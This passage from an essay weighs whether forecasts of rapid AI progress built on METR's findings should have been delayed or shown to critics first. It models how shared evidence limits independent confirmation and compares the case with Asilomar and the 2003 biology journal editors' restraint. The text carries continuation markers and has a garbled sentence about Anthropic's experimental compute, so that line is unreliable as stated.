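The other main objection concerned informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said AI made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, but both Cotra and Tadepalli had used them to show that AI could explain the whole acceleration. Tadepalli's first review had assumed a sevenfold increase in researchers' speed. Tadepalli later found this hard to believe, because it implied that Anthropic would rather dismiss 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI models. A survey of OpenAI's researchers implied a speedup closer to 1.3 times.

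These are good objections, but they don't refute the forecast. One of Lifland and colleagues' methods extended the recent pace of progress, without assuming that AI would speed it up further, and still produced a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2027. METR may also have seen evidence that Anthropic removed about the computing power for experiments. Neither Tadepalli nor the AI Futures Project could read the full document they were arguing about.

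### Would waiting have helped?

Delaying the AI Futures Project's forecast would have kept very little secret, because METR's headline result and Cotra's extrapolation from it were already public. The project therefore had little to gain from asking whether the forecast was too dangerous to release, and it might have been more useful to ask whether the forecast was right.

If the group had waited until 28 November, it could have dealt with the argument about computing power. The delay would have been 18 days, or about 8% of the time left before the middle of 2027. For a minister who might act on the warning, that is a modest loss of time, but not a trivial one if the forecast is correct. However, Tadepalli wrote partly in response to the forecast, and might not have written the criticism if the group had not published.

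Showing a draft to two or three likely critics for a week would have been a better compromise. It would have taken about 3% of the same period, and one of the critics might well have raised the question of computing power. Correcting a forecast after release is less reliable. Likes are a crude measure, but Tadepalli's post of 22 November received about a third as many as the forecast it criticised.

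The choice of critics matters, because the people who responded to METR were already consulting one another. Cotra thanked Greenblatt for help with modelling, and Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo for comments. Four days later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and their colleagues published the AI Futures Project's update, which used a simple model by Davidson as one of its methods. Tadepalli's calculations used a model by Greenblatt. Such consultation is normal in research and catches many mistakes, but it also means that these forecasts don't count as separate confirmations of METR's finding.

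Suppose METR's estimate has a typical error of 1, and each analyst who uses it adds an independent error of 0.5. One analyst's typical error is

√(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12

Averaging five analysts reduces only the part they added themselves:

√(1² + 0.5²/5) = 1.02

If each analyst had a separate source as good as METR, their average would have a typical error of only 0.50. Five forecasts that depend on one source are therefore only slightly more reliable than a single forecast. The real forecasters also had other evidence, so their average was somewhat more reliable than this.

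By consulting each other, these forecasters could therefore catch errors in their modelling, as Tadepalli's second look did, but not errors in evidence hidden from all of them.

### Asilomar and the journals

Biologists have twice organised restraint on a much larger scale. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg was planning to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, heard about the plan and phoned him to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed the experiment.

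Within two years, other researchers had found an easy way to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. A growing number of laboratories could now try similar experiments, so one researcher's caution no longer offered much protection. In July 1974, Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone the experiments that most worried the group. As far as anybody knows, no laboratory broke this moratorium. The following February, about 140 people, mostly scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They replaced the moratorium with safety precautions that were stricter for experiments judged riskier, and kept a few experiments off limits.

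The first pause lasted seven months, and strict rules followed it. The disasters that people feared have not happened. James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, signed the 1974 letter and later regretted it. In hindsight, the restraint may mainly have delayed useful work, though nobody could have known that in 1974. The delay was tolerable because scientists could still do the experiments afterwards.

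After the anthrax attacks of 2001, some people worried that biology papers might help terrorists. In February 2003 a group of journal editors, including those of *Science*, *Nature* and the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, issued a joint statement. They agreed that if an editor concluded that a paper's potential harm outweighed its potential benefit, the authors should change the paper or the journal should not publish it.

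Each journal still decided alone, without a vote among the editors on individual papers. An author rejected by one journal could therefore try another, and one lenient editor would be enough to get the paper published. Under the agreement, every editor was to be somewhat more careful, which resembles the threshold rule more than a joint decision.

A 2005 case resembles the situation of an AI forecaster. Lawrence Wein and Yifan Liu had calculated how many people a terrorist could poison by putting botulinum toxin into the American milk supply. A government health official asked the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* not to publish their paper, calling it a road map for terrorists. The journal delayed the paper for about a month while the Academy met officials, then published it. Bruce Alberts, the Academy's president, explained that the information was already public and that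 the analysis could help people defend the milk supply. The consultation delayed the paper but did not change it, much like Epoch AI's three discussions.

### Who could coordinate AI forecasters?

Berg's group could reach most of the people it needed to persuade. The experiments required a laboratory, special materials and training, and the leading researchers knew who was doing them. Most of the scientists involved worked in universities or public institutes and depended on grants, so funders could enforce the rules that followed. Berg later observed that a similar agreement would be harder to reach once many of the scientists worked for companies.

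The journal editors were few enough to meet in one room, and they controlled access to the respected journals that a biologist in 2003 needed to get credit for a discovery. Few biologists put their papers online before a journal published them.

People who forecast AI from public data have no such gatekeepers. The AI Futures Project, Cotra, Mowshowitz and Tadepalli all published on their own blogs or a forum, where no editor could have stopped them, and no funder controls them all. Bostrom and colleagues warned that people in a unilateralist situation may be unable to identify one another, and someone who notices a trend in a public table usually can't tell who else has noticed it. An appeal like Berg's would also be awkward, because asking everyone not to publish a particular trend more or less publishes it. Berg could name the dangerous experiments because readers still needed a laboratory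 to carry them out.

Findings that depend on private data are different, because a few companies hold the data and know whom they have given access. By October 2026, Anthropic was working with METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as outside evaluators, and was in early talks with several others. A group of that size could agree on common rules, as the editors did in 2003. For example, all the evaluators could insist on the right, which METR has, to disclose when redactions affect their conclusions, so that a company could not avoid this condition by choosing a different evaluator.

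But the people who made these decisions at Asilomar and the journals were mostly scientists judging other people's work. In AI, the company that controls the evidence is also the subject of the report and a competitor in the race that the report might intensify. Evaluators could reduce this conflict of interest by letting an outsider settle disputes over redactions. The outsider would need clearance to read everything and no stake in the company.
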